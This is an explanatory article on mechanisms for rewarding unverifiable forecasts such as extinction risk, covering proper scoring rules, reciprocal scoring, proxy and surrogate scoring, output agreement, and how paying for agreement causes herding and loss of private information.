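# Reciprocal scoring, the Bayesian truth serum and other ways to reward forecasts that can never be checked

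## Why forecasts of extinction cannot be scored in the ordinary way

Reciprocal scoring, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum reward people for forecasts or judgements that nobody can check, based on how each person's answer compares with other people's. Economists and computer scientists have proposed many such methods since 2004, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25. Their intended uses include grading homework, labelling images, estimating the effects of government policies and forecasting human extinction, which is among the hardest.

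Ordinary forecasting does not need methods like reciprocal scoring. On Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and earn reputation points, the site scores each forecast at the question's *resolution*, the moment when its answer becomes known. This works well for elections and product launches, but it depends on conditions that a question about extinction does not meet.

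### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. An obvious formula can reward forecasters for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. If she reports her belief, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected score is 0.7.

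Under a *proper scoring rule*, stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) dates to a 1950 paper by Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and an organiser can subtract it from a fixed prize. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. Her expected penalty is

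*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²
= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot change the term *p*(1 − *p*) in her expected penalty. The other term, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when her report *r* equals her belief *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best to report what she believes. Misreporting raises her expected penalty by exactly (*r* − *p*)².

The argument assumes that she cares only about her expected payment. This is not quite true of people who dislike risk, and *Lossed in Translation* cites work from 1970 showing that risk aversion leads them to shade their reports away from 0 and 1. The argument also assumes that she will collect the money, and value it equally, whichever way the question turns out.

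### Four kinds of question without a usable answer

Some questions will be answered too late to reward the people now forecasting them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century.

Other questions concern a counterfactual, a world that did not happen. A government that orders people to wear masks never observes how many people would have died without the order. Karger and colleagues warn against asking for expected deaths if a mandate comes and expected deaths if it does not, and treating the difference as the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is already bad, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate. Asking her to assume that the government imposes the mandate at once, with all else equal, removes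 this confusion. But the question can then never be answered, because at most one of the two worlds will exist.

Other facts are known only to the respondent. Lehmann's example is a drug trial whose organisers ask participants what side effects they felt and whether they drank alcohol. Extinction questions are rarely about facts of this kind.

Lastly, the event may prevent the payment. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and will pay her after the quarter ends. If the firm fails, the adviser gets nothing, so she has an incentive to say zero.

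Extinction questions tend to combine these problems. "Will humanity be extinct by 2100?" is decades from resolution, and if the answer were yes, nobody would be left to pay or receive a reward. Policy-makers would most like to know how much a given measure would lower the risk, which is also a counterfactual question.

### When the event cancels the payment

Take a forecaster whose prize is 1 minus her Brier penalty. If humanity survives, the outcome is 0, her penalty is *r*² and she collects 1 − *r*². If humanity dies out she collects nothing. Her expected pay is therefore

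(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²).

A forecaster's belief *p* affects her expected score only through a multiplier that doesn't depend on her report *r*, so unless she is certain of extinction, she maximizes her expected score by reporting *r* = 0. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely expects a score of 0.1 if she reports zero and 0.019 if she reports 90%. Other proper rules have the same problem, because if humanity survives, they all give the best score to someone who reported zero.

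Extinction is the extreme case of a general result. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and values money *w* times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, her best report under the Brier score is *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*), which equals *p* only when *w* is 1. More broadly, multiplying a proper score by a factor that differs between outcomes generally makes it improper, a result that Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, take from a 1982 lemma by the statistician Dennis Lindley. A payment made only with some probability keeps the score proper as long as that probability is the same for every outcome, so occasional random checks can work.

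*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* makes the fair point that many catastrophes would be survivable or slow, so the payment could still be worth something. That raises *w* above zero, but a low *w* still pulls the report far below what the forecaster believes. If she believes a disaster is 10% likely and thinks money afterwards would be worth a tenth of what it is worth today, her best report is about 1.1%.

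Unequal weights can also push forecasts up. Hoga and Lehmann studied Metaculus questions such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. Such a question can resolve yes on any day, with points awarded soon after, but it can resolve no only at the deadline. A forecaster who prefers her points early therefore has an incentive to overstate the chance of a yes. The researchers compared 798 of these open-ended questions with 775 that had a scheduled date, using forecasts from 202 people who had answered many of both. In their fitted model, the average forecast for events that happened 30% of the time was 32.9% on scheduled questions and 36.4% on open-ended ones, and for open-ended events that happened 70% of the time it was 79%.

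The comparison is observational, and people might just overrate sudden events. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions asking whether something would *not* happen. This rules out a general habit of giving high numbers, but people who overrate sudden events would produce the same pattern. Even so, points on a website seem to be enough to distort the forecasts people report. The median forecast in the data had a horizon of only 118 days, and Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow with the horizon.

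If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to be rewarded for an early yes resolution, so forecasters only have an incentive to push their forecasts towards zero. For a disaster that would kill, say, a tenth of humanity, they have incentives to forecast both too high and too low, and an organiser could not easily tell which was stronger.

One way to bet on extinction is for the optimist to pay the pessimist up front and be repaid with more if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects artificial intelligence to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky got $100 at once and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030 (Econlib, 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second taker, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. These bets measure belief only crudely. Caplan saw the first mainly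 as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles over the period. By the same reasoning, someone who gives extinction within four years a 1% chance should be willing to pay only about a quarter of a percentage point more in annual interest than someone who gives it no chance. Ordinary differences in patience and creditworthiness affect interest rates far more than that.

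In *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a market in places at a stocked and staffed shelter, perhaps in a mine, because they would keep their value until very near the end. The shelter would sell places for future dates, some valid only if a named event occurs, such as the United States and Russia breaking off relations. The price of a place would rise as traders came to expect a disaster that the shelter's occupants could survive. It would carry no information about a disaster that killed them too, such as one that caused human extinction.

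### Weak incentives at small probabilities

Even if forecasters could still be paid after an extinction, the payment would give them little reason to be accurate at the probabilities usually in dispute. If the true chance of extinction is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, her expected Brier penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, or about eight cents on a $1,000 prize. With some eight billion people alive, the difference between those two probabilities is roughly 70 million expected deaths. Reporting 40% when the true chance is 50% would cost her $10, more than 120 times as much.

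The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and much steeper near zero. Reporting 0.1% when you believe 1% lowers your expected score by about 0.014, and reporting 40% when you believe 50% lowers it by about 0.020, so the two errors are penalised similarly. But a forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity, a penalty no organiser can collect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) still recommends the logarithmic rule for extinction questions, though the rule does not solve the problem that extinction would cancel the payment.

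Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also report a dispute over whether to use a proper scoring rule here. Some scholars hold that underestimating an extinction risk is so much worse than overestimating it that the scoring should penalize underestimates more heavily. They would instead keep the forecasts neutral and let policy-makers weigh the two errors afterwards, since forecasters who bias their numbers for a good cause will soon lose credibility. That seems right, and it applies to any substitute scheme too, because a deliberately biased number is no use to a policy-maker who wants to apply her own weighting.

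### Honesty, effort and accuracy

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski et al., 2017) says that proper scoring of geopolitical forecasts is meant to make forecasters work, make them report truthfully, and show who is more accurate. People often confuse these aims. Honesty means reporting what one believes, effort means working to form a good belief, and accuracy means being right. Someone who thinks about a question for two seconds, comes to believe 5% and reports 5% is honest but has made little effort.

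*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) separates honesty from effort by modelling a forecaster who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Today she may flip it as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. She would be honest in reporting one half without flipping at all, or the coin's true bias after flipping it for ever. Under every proper rule she reports what she believes when she stops, but how many times she flips depends on the rule. More flips always raise her expected score, though by less and less. When flips are cheap relative to the prize, her average error shrinks only with the fourth root of the cost per flip, so halving the error takes a prize sixteen times as large.

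Without payment, forecasters' honesty may hold up better than their effort. Hoga and Lehmann point to research finding that people strongly prefer to be honest and to look honest. Lehmann notes that a respondent with no reward at stake has no reason to put effort into finding out more. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock hope to recruit people who would study extinction for its own sake, but they admit that few fit the profile. So forecasts of extinction probably lack effort more than honesty, and payment can probably do more to increase effort. Nobody can observe the accuracy of these forecasts without a resolution, and a group of honest, hard-working forecasters can still all be wrong if the evidence is poor.

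### Signals, common priors and equilibrium

If events cannot determine the payment, other people's answers have to, and the theory of how that works uses a few terms from game theory. Suppose Ana and Ben, who do not know each other, each eat one meal at a new restaurant. Ana's meal gives her a *signal*, a piece of evidence. Her signal is private because only she tasted the meal. A newspaper review that both had read would be a public signal.

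Before eating, Ana and Ben both think the restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and both know that a good restaurant serves a good meal nine times in ten and a bad one twice in ten. Economists call this assumption, that people start from the same probabilities and differ only in the signals they receive, a *common prior*. It allows Ana to learn about Ben's meal from her own. Before eating, she gives Ben a 55% chance of a good meal. She raises that to 77% if her own meal is good and lowers it to 28% if it is bad.

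Now a restaurant guide offers each of them $10 if their verdicts match. If Ben reports honestly, Ana should too, because "good" is the more likely match after a good meal and "bad" after a bad one. The same holds for Ben, so their honest strategies form an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. This is a weaker guarantee than the Brier score's, under which honesty is best whatever anyone else does, so Lehmann advises scoring against the truth whenever it is available. Honesty is Ana's best strategy only while she expects Ben to be honest. If she expects him to say "good" regardless of his meal, she should say "good" as well. Both diners always saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium, called an *uninformative equilibrium*. Honest diners would match 75% of the time, while diners who always say "good" would match every time, so the guide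 would pay out more money and learn nothing about the food.

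## Reciprocal scoring: paying forecasters to predict another group's forecasts

The restaurant guide that pays Ana and Ben when their verdicts match uses the simplest scheme of this kind, *output agreement*. Its first large use was a computer game, described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004). The game paired strangers at random over the internet, showed both the same picture and gave them points when they typed the same word. Players weren't asked to describe the picture, but it was all they had in common, so describing it gave them the best chance of a match. In four months, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels.

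Players could also win by typing "a" for every picture, if enough of them agreed on it through a popular website. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to detect this from a sudden drop in the time players took to agree. The game could then pair people with recordings of earlier, honest sessions. It could also ban any word that a pair had already used. An organiser who wants a probability of extinction has a harder job. Forecasters can settle on 0% or 1% without a website, because both are obvious answers, and the organiser cannot ban either, because either might be close to the truth.

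John Maynard Keynes, in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she expects other readers to pick rather than the ones she finds prettiest. Since the others are doing the same, she has to guess what they think everyone else will choose. In a passage quoted in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’*, Keynes wrote that some people take this reasoning to the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

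Karger and colleagues cite the contest as one precedent for reciprocal scoring. They hope that if the entrants are good enough, and all know it, each will expect the others to have judged carefully. Predicting the others' answers would then be the same task as working out the truth.

### Scoring against the crowd

A forecaster could be scored against a whole crowd instead of one stranger. A crowd's average estimate is usually closer to the truth than a single person's, so it makes a better target. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski and colleagues keep the Brier score but replace the outcome with a *proxy* that the organiser calculates from everyone's forecasts. A forecaster who reports *r* when the proxy is *q* scores 1 − (*r* − *q*)², and she learns her score as soon as the forecasts are in.

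The proxy depends on who happens to take part. If its average is *m* and its variance is *v*, the forecaster's expected score is

1 − (*r* − *m*)² − *v*.

Her best report is therefore *m*. This equals the true probability only if the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning right on average, even if any particular proxy is wrong. If the crowd tends to be three percentage points too high, a forecaster who believes 1% and knows about the bias should report 4%. Witkowski and colleagues concede that a proxy made from forecasts will be slightly biased in practice, but they doubt that forecasters would know in which direction. This defence is weaker for extinction, because people have debated it in public for years and forecasters may have a fair idea of where the others stand.

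For their proxy, Witkowski and colleagues move the average forecast away from 50%, because an average is too close to 50% when people hold separate pieces of evidence. They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. If two forecasters each privately see one flip land heads, each should give heads a 68% chance on the next flip, but someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. Their formula turns an average of *a* into *a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²), which moves 70% to 84%. If both forecasters had seen the same flip, 68% would have been right and the average would have needed no adjustment. Forecasters of extinction largely read the same arguments, and nobody knows how much of their evidence overlaps. Whether to adjust the average matters a great deal at low probabilities, where the same formula turns 5% into 0.3%.

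Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament whose questions had already resolved. For pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, they checked how often different scores identified the better one. With 30 questions, scores based on real outcomes did so an estimated 82% of the time, and proxy scores 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, probably because a few outcomes involve a lot of luck. But the researchers calculated the proxy scores afterwards, so the test shows only that the crowd's view can help to identify good forecasters, not how people forecast when the proxy determines their pay. Lehmann reports a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues that did reward people this way, on low-probability events. Participants' forecasts were more accurate than those of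 people without this incentive, and about as accurate as under the Brier score.

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2018) try to remove the proxy's bias. They build a reference answer from other people's reports, estimate how often it is wrong, and correct the scores for that error rate. Estimating the error rate requires many comparable questions, which will be hard to find for human extinction.

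### Two teams that predict each other

Reciprocal scoring draws its crowd from forecasters with strong records. The organiser divides them at random into two teams that have no contact and asks each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. Her prize falls as the squared distance between her forecast and that median grows. The other team is her *reference panel*, the group whose forecasts hers is scored against. Karger and colleagues use the median because a few extreme forecasts can distort a mean.

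Lehmann describes the scheme a little differently. Everyone in a group earns a reward for how close the group's median comes to the other group's, whereas the original definition scores each forecaster individually. Lehmann's version would give people less reason to work, because one member of a large team can rarely move its median.

The organiser can pay everyone within days, even if the question will not resolve for a century or concerns human extinction, after which nobody could be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose attaching a reciprocal question to every long-run question in a tournament. A team forecasting engineered pandemics 25 years ahead would then learn almost at once how well it had predicted another team's forecasts. The method is useful only if the best way to predict the other team is to work out the truth.

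### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues make the case for reciprocal scoring with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. None of them knows what the others plan to do. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, each wins a large prize, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

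It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, because anyone who changes her answer alone loses the prize. The same is true of 100 million, or 0. The organiser does not know which answer is best. The forecasters would do best to agree on 0, which wins the same prize for no work.

Karger and colleagues add three premises to rule out the two worse equilibria. First, Anna is a good-faith forecaster who always does the research, and Bob and Charlie know that someone like her is taking part. Second, the prize is large enough to make the research worthwhile. Third, everyone believes that all who do the research will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie therefore know that at least one answer will come from research. Each can win only by giving that answer too, and can find it only by doing the research himself. Karger and colleagues conclude that only the high-effort equilibrium remains,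 even with a million forecasters and even if nobody knows which of them is Anna.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose Anna says 500 million while Bob and Charlie both say 0. Nobody wins, and if Bob alone switches to 500 million, Charlie's 0 still prevents a match. The research would take Bob time and earn him nothing, and the same goes for Charlie. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is also an equilibrium. The premises do establish that the high-effort answer is the only one that can win the prize. But knowing about Anna does not give Bob a reason to work unless he also expects Charlie to work.

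### How the premises hold up with real teams

For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues replace the simplified all-or-nothing prize with the squared distance from the other team's median. Charlie can then no longer ruin Bob's chances by himself, but one honest forecaster isn't enough to protect them either. If one member of a five-person panel says 500 million and the other four say 0, the median is 0, and so is Bob's best answer. He has a reason to do the research only if he expects most of the panel to have done it. The original premise required one known good-faith forecaster, while the practical scheme requires two teams that mostly act in good faith and expect it of each other. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock come close to saying this when they write that the method works only if each team assumes the other is playing "a purely epistemic game", meaning that it is only trying to find the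 right answer.

Squared distance also makes it harder to offer a large enough prize when probabilities are small, a weakness it shares with the Brier score. If Bob's first guess at the panel's median is 6%, and a week of research would lead him to the correct figure of 1%, the research earns him $2.50 of a $1,000 prize. Unless the organiser measures distance on a logarithmic scale, Bob's main reason to do the research has to be his own wish to be right, which Karger and colleagues include in their formal model.

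The most demanding premise is that research leads everyone to the same answer. Karger and colleagues call this a common prior, but people with a common prior in the usual sense can still reach different conclusions if they have seen different evidence. Here Bob has to expect the others to reach the same conclusion he does. That is reasonable if a standard calculation settles the question. If the question is contested, he might do the research honestly, arrive at 10%, and still expect most of the panel to arrive at 1%. The prize would then reward him for reporting something near 1%.

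Even when research leads everyone to the same answer, that answer may be wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that two teams can converge because they share a misconception. They can also converge because they have read the same thing. In *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls trying to judge which measures against COVID-19 worked, deciding that one paper was clearly the best, and relying on its results. He suspects that forecasters would do the same. If two teams relied on the same paper, they would agree closely, but their agreement would be no better evidence than the paper itself.

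### Biased colleagues, laziness and cheating

Karger and colleagues admit that reciprocal scoring is not "knave-proof" and discuss four ways forecasters might depart from honest, careful reporting. Forecasters might leave out evidence that the other team probably lacks, which is a problem for every scheme that pays for agreement. They might also adjust for colleagues' biases, be lazy or cheat.

A forecaster who thinks the other team is too relaxed about pandemics may lower her own forecast to match. The proposed remedy is to recruit only people with strong records, in particular superforecasters, who did exceptionally well on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. If she trusts them to be unbiased, she has no reason to adjust her forecast. Alexander points out that without this restriction, good forecasters will correctly predict that the poor ones will give poor answers, and everyone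 will converge on those answers.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that forecasters must not be able to guess the other team's leanings. A forecaster who thinks the other team are China hawks obsessed with biological war can skip the research and imitate them. Recruiting superforecasters helps because their politics are hard to guess. But if forecasters believe that superforecasters tend to play down remote disasters, they have an incentive to do the same, whether or not the belief is true.

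To discourage laziness, the organiser can pick people who value their reputation for rigour and require everyone to contribute regularly and visibly to the team's discussions. Karger and colleagues also suggest a competition within each team for the best written rationales, with outside judges marking them for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. This helps because the reward does not depend on what the other team does. Judges can tell whether a rationale engages with the evidence even though nobody can check the forecast, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the forecaster reasoned her way to the number or chose it first and then found reasons for it.

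A forecaster could cheat by asking a friend on the other team roughly where its median will be, and so avoid doing any research, even though one friend can hardly move the median of a dozen people. Karger and colleagues would keep team membership anonymous and monitor the discussions for sloppy or biased thinking. They would also consider using more than two teams, which would make a single friend much less informative, and scoring each forecaster against the combined forecast of all the others or against individuals picked at random. Alexander is unsure whether anonymity would stop a dedicated cheat, though he notes that all tournaments are open to cheating in theory and most work well enough anyway.

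Anonymity also doesn't stop people from settling on the same answer without any contact. Alexander thinks that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer becomes the *Schelling point*, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. That is plausible for careful people interested in the question. For a tired forecaster with thirty questions left, a round number or the best-known published estimate may work just as well as a Schelling point.

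### Predicting schools of thought

Reciprocal scoring works best when forecasters expect the panel to agree, but on many questions experts belong to well-known camps. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) studied one such case in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools by how aggressive each thought China's intentions were and how strong it thought China was. They described each school's view in an 800-word essay, which they then cut to about 80 words. They also estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures. For example, they estimated that the most alarmed school would give a 70% chance that China would match American military strength, and the least alarmed school 10%.

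The researchers then asked how much each school would change its forecasts if history had gone differently. They estimated that the most alarmed school would have put the chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years at 32% instead of 39% if Taiwan had spent more on its defence. Such small changes suggested to them that some fierce disputes about past policy matter less than participants believe. But they produced every number themselves and scored no forecasters, and they accept that they may have misread what the experts meant. They suggest working more closely with each school's supporters.

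Karger and colleagues treat this as a variant of reciprocal scoring, in which the best forecasters are those who can predict what each school would forecast. To run it as a tournament, an organiser would need to collect real forecasts from members of each school and reward people for predicting them. Forecasters would know each school's leanings from the start and would have to turn its arguments into probabilities. Karger and colleagues expect the method to help less experienced forecasters and make mistakes easier to trace, but to burden highly skilled forecasters with needless procedure.

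The variant does not need to assume that research leads everyone to the same answer, because each school can have its own. That makes it attractive for questions about extinction, where a single median can hide deep disagreement. However, it rewards forecasters only for understanding the schools. The hope is that someone who understands all of them will combine their views into a better forecast of her own, but she earns nothing for producing that forecast, which is the one a policy-maker wants.

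## Why paying for agreement can discard private knowledge

A forecaster under reciprocal scoring may find something important and still have a reason to leave it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues give the example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. If she doubts that anyone on the other team will see it, it does not change the median she expects from them, so she can expect a better score if she ignores it.

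This is *herding*, in which a forecaster moves her report toward what she expects others to say and leaves out what she knows privately, without any agreement between them. In coordination, people settle on the same answer to collect the reward without honest work. A herding forecaster has done the work, and her report is a careful estimate of what other people will say. Keeping the teams anonymous makes coordination harder but does nothing to prevent herding.

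Economists more often use "herding" for people who act one after another and copy those who went before. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, note that private knowledge goes to waste in both cases, but for very different reasons. Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters cannot see the other team's forecasts but herd because they can guess them. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that the method gives forecasters an incentive to predict which opinion will be mainstream among forecasters rather than what will happen.

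### Output agreement and common knowledge

Lehmann explains the problem with a picture of a lynx in the image-labelling game. A player who recognises the animal as an Iberian lynx will still type "lynx", because her partner probably does not know the species and the more exact label would not match. The organiser gets a correct label, but a less informative one than the player could have given.

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. If a scheme asks two people the same question and pays them more the closer their answers are, it always has an equilibrium in which both give the best answer based on their *common knowledge*, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on without end. If both players can recognise a lynx but only one can recognise the Iberian species, only "lynx" is common knowledge.

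They also prove that no other scheme can guarantee a more specific answer unless its designer assumes something about who knows what. The proof uses one well-informed person among others who have seen nothing. The others' reports are the same whatever she has seen, so the organiser cannot use them to tell which of her possible answers is honest. Lehmann mentions that a bias can still lead people to give specific answers. People often overestimate how many others share their views, and a player who wrongly assumes that everyone knows the Iberian lynx will type its full name.

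People who try to work out each other's answers may give even less accurate answers than their common knowledge allows. Waggoner and Chen show this with an abstract example that can be applied to two bridge inspectors, Fay and Gus. A bridge is sound with probability 40%, slightly cracked with probability 35% and badly cracked with probability 25%, and any crack makes it unsafe. Fay notices every crack but cannot tell how bad it is. Gus notices only bad cracks. Each says "safe" or "unsafe", and they win a prize if they agree.

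When Gus sees no crack, there is a 53% chance that the bridge is sound, so his honest answer is "safe". When Fay sees a crack, she knows that the bridge is unsafe, but there is a 58% chance that the crack is slight and Gus will say "safe", so she says "safe" too. She therefore says "safe" about every bridge, and once Gus works this out, so does he. Both inspectors then call a badly cracked bridge safe even though they know it is unsafe.

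Reciprocal scoring pays by squared distance, which makes the failure less extreme. Suppose the inspectors state the probability that the bridge is unsafe. If Gus sees a bad crack, his honest answer is 100%. But Fay can't tell how bad the crack is and knows Gus may have missed it, so she would say 69%, and Gus can expect to be paid most if he says 69% too. If Fay expects him to do this, both move to 62%. Waggoner and Chen prove that with squared distance, repeating this reasoning always leads to the average implied by common knowledge, which here is 60%, the probability before anyone looked at the bridge.

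### Forecasters who also care about the truth

Fay and Gus care only about the prize. Karger and colleagues also allow for a forecaster's own wish to be right, in a formal model based on Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*. The organiser wants to know a number θ, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each forecaster chooses an effort *e*, at a cost *C*(*e*), and receives a private signal drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/*e*. More effort therefore brings the signal closer to the truth on average. She then submits a forecast *f*, and her overall satisfaction is

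−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *F*)² − *C*(*e*),

where *F* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for agreement. Differentiating with respect to *f* and setting the result to zero gives her best forecast:

*f* = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of *F*) / (α + π).

The formula printed in the paper lacks the division by α + π. Without it, a forecaster with α and π both equal to 1, who expected both the truth and the average to be 100 million, would have to forecast 200 million. The slip does not affect Karger and colleagues' conclusion. The forecaster's best estimate of θ is her own signal. She expects the others' signals to average θ, so if they report honestly, her best estimate of *F* is also her own signal. She should therefore report that signal however large the prize is.

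This works only because the forecasters have no public information. Karger and colleagues assume that before doing research, everyone considers all values of θ equally likely. In their model, nobody has seen a published estimate or knows how many people past pandemics killed. Without public information to coordinate on, a forecaster has no better guide to the others' answers than her own research.

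### Adding a public signal

Morris and Shin's model is nearly the same, but everyone also sees a public signal. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision. The forecaster's private signal is *x*, with precision *b*, and the public signal is *y*, with precision *c*. The share of her concern that goes to agreeing with others is *r* = π/(α + π), which ranges from 0, when she cares only about the truth, to 1, when she cares only about the prize.

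Her best estimate of θ weights each signal by its precision:

*T* = (*bx* + *cy*)/(*b* + *c*).

Now suppose that all the others put weight *k* on their private signals and 1 − *k* on the public one. The errors in their private signals cancel out in the average, so she expects the average to be *kT* + (1 − *k*)*y*. Her best forecast is then

(1 − *r*)*T* + *r*[*kT* + (1 − *k*)*y*]
= (1 − *r* + *rk*)*T* + *r*(1 − *k*)*y*.

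Her private signal enters this only through *T*, where it has weight *b*/(*b* + *c*). Its total weight in her forecast is therefore (1 − *r* + *rk*)*b*/(*b* + *c*). In equilibrium she behaves like everyone else, so this must equal *k*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (1 − *r*)*b* / ((1 − *r*)*b* + *c*).

Suppose the public estimate is 100 million deaths, the forecaster's own research points to 500 million, and the two are equally precise. The table shows what she should forecast. The last column gives the typical error of the average forecast of 50 such forecasters, as a percentage of the public estimate's typical error.

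| *r* | Weight on her private signal | Her forecast | Error of the average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 300 million | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 233 million | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1/11 | 136 million | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 million | 100% |

At *r* = 0.9, an organiser who pays 50 people to do research gets an average that is barely better than the estimate they had all already read, even though they all do the research and act rationally. Morris and Shin also prove that this equilibrium is the only one, so the organiser cannot fix the problem by persuading forecasters to switch to a better one.

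The weight on a private signal falls because the signal is weaker evidence about other people's beliefs than about the world. If the private and public signals are equally precise, the forecaster puts a weight of 1/2 on her private signal when she estimates θ, 1/4 when she estimates what others believe, and 1/8 when she estimates what they think others believe. The further she takes the reasoning that Keynes described, the closer her estimate gets to the public signal.

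Even forecasters who care only about the truth don't produce the most accurate average, as the last column shows. Averaging many forecasts cancels out the errors in private signals but not the error in the public signal, which everyone shares. The average would be most accurate if each of the 50 forecasters put a weight of 50/51 on her own signal, which would cut the error to 14%. Honest forecasters put only half their weight there, and paying for agreement lowers that weight further. Morris and Shin caution that private signals in practice often contain shared errors too, so averaging would help less than calculated here. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, disputes their wider conclusion that more accurate public information can do harm, but the weights in the table do not depend on that conclusion.

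Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes because, in a model without public information, a larger prize makes forecasters work harder. Once there is a public signal, a larger prize also raises *r*, so forecasters report less of what they learn. It can even reduce the work they do because, as Morris and Shin point out, people have less reason to gather costly private information if they will give it little weight. When the public and private signals are equally precise, raising the prize in this model always weakens the incentive to improve one's private signal.

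### Which evidence people choose to read

In laboratory games based on this model, people usually give public information too much weight, but less than it predicts. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) attributes the gap partly to inattention and partly to people reasoning only a few steps about one another. This suggests that real forecasters would herd less than the table implies.

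The results are less reassuring when people choose their own evidence. Myatt and Wallace (2008) point out in *On the Sources and Value of Information* that few sources are purely public or purely private. Two people can read the same long report and come away with different impressions, which makes it partly private. In their 2012 model, sources differ in accuracy and in clarity, meaning how easy they are to understand. People who want to match each other focus on the clearest sources, even inaccurate ones, and consult fewer sources as matching becomes more important.

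Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018) tested this in *Clarity Trumps Content* with pairs of players who could buy signals from two sources. Both sources cost the same and were equally useful for working out the truth. One was precise but open to different interpretations, while the other was less precise but gave both players nearly the same impression. When the reward for matching was strong, players ignored the precise source, even when signals were cheap and the theory predicted they would buy both. If forecasters of extinction behave the same way, they will give more weight to a headline number from a well-known survey than to a long technical analysis, even if the analysis is better.

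### Large teams as a remedy

Karger and colleagues reply that a large team whose members share information freely will rarely miss anything useful. Suppose each person on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the untranslated article. In a team of 50, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster can safely assume that the other team knows about it, so she should use it.

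Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that, taken to its limit, the method just bans insider trading, since nobody gains from using a secret. That leaves the loss of private knowledge unsolved. Stock exchanges ban insider trading to protect other traders, but someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe would want the insiders' knowledge.

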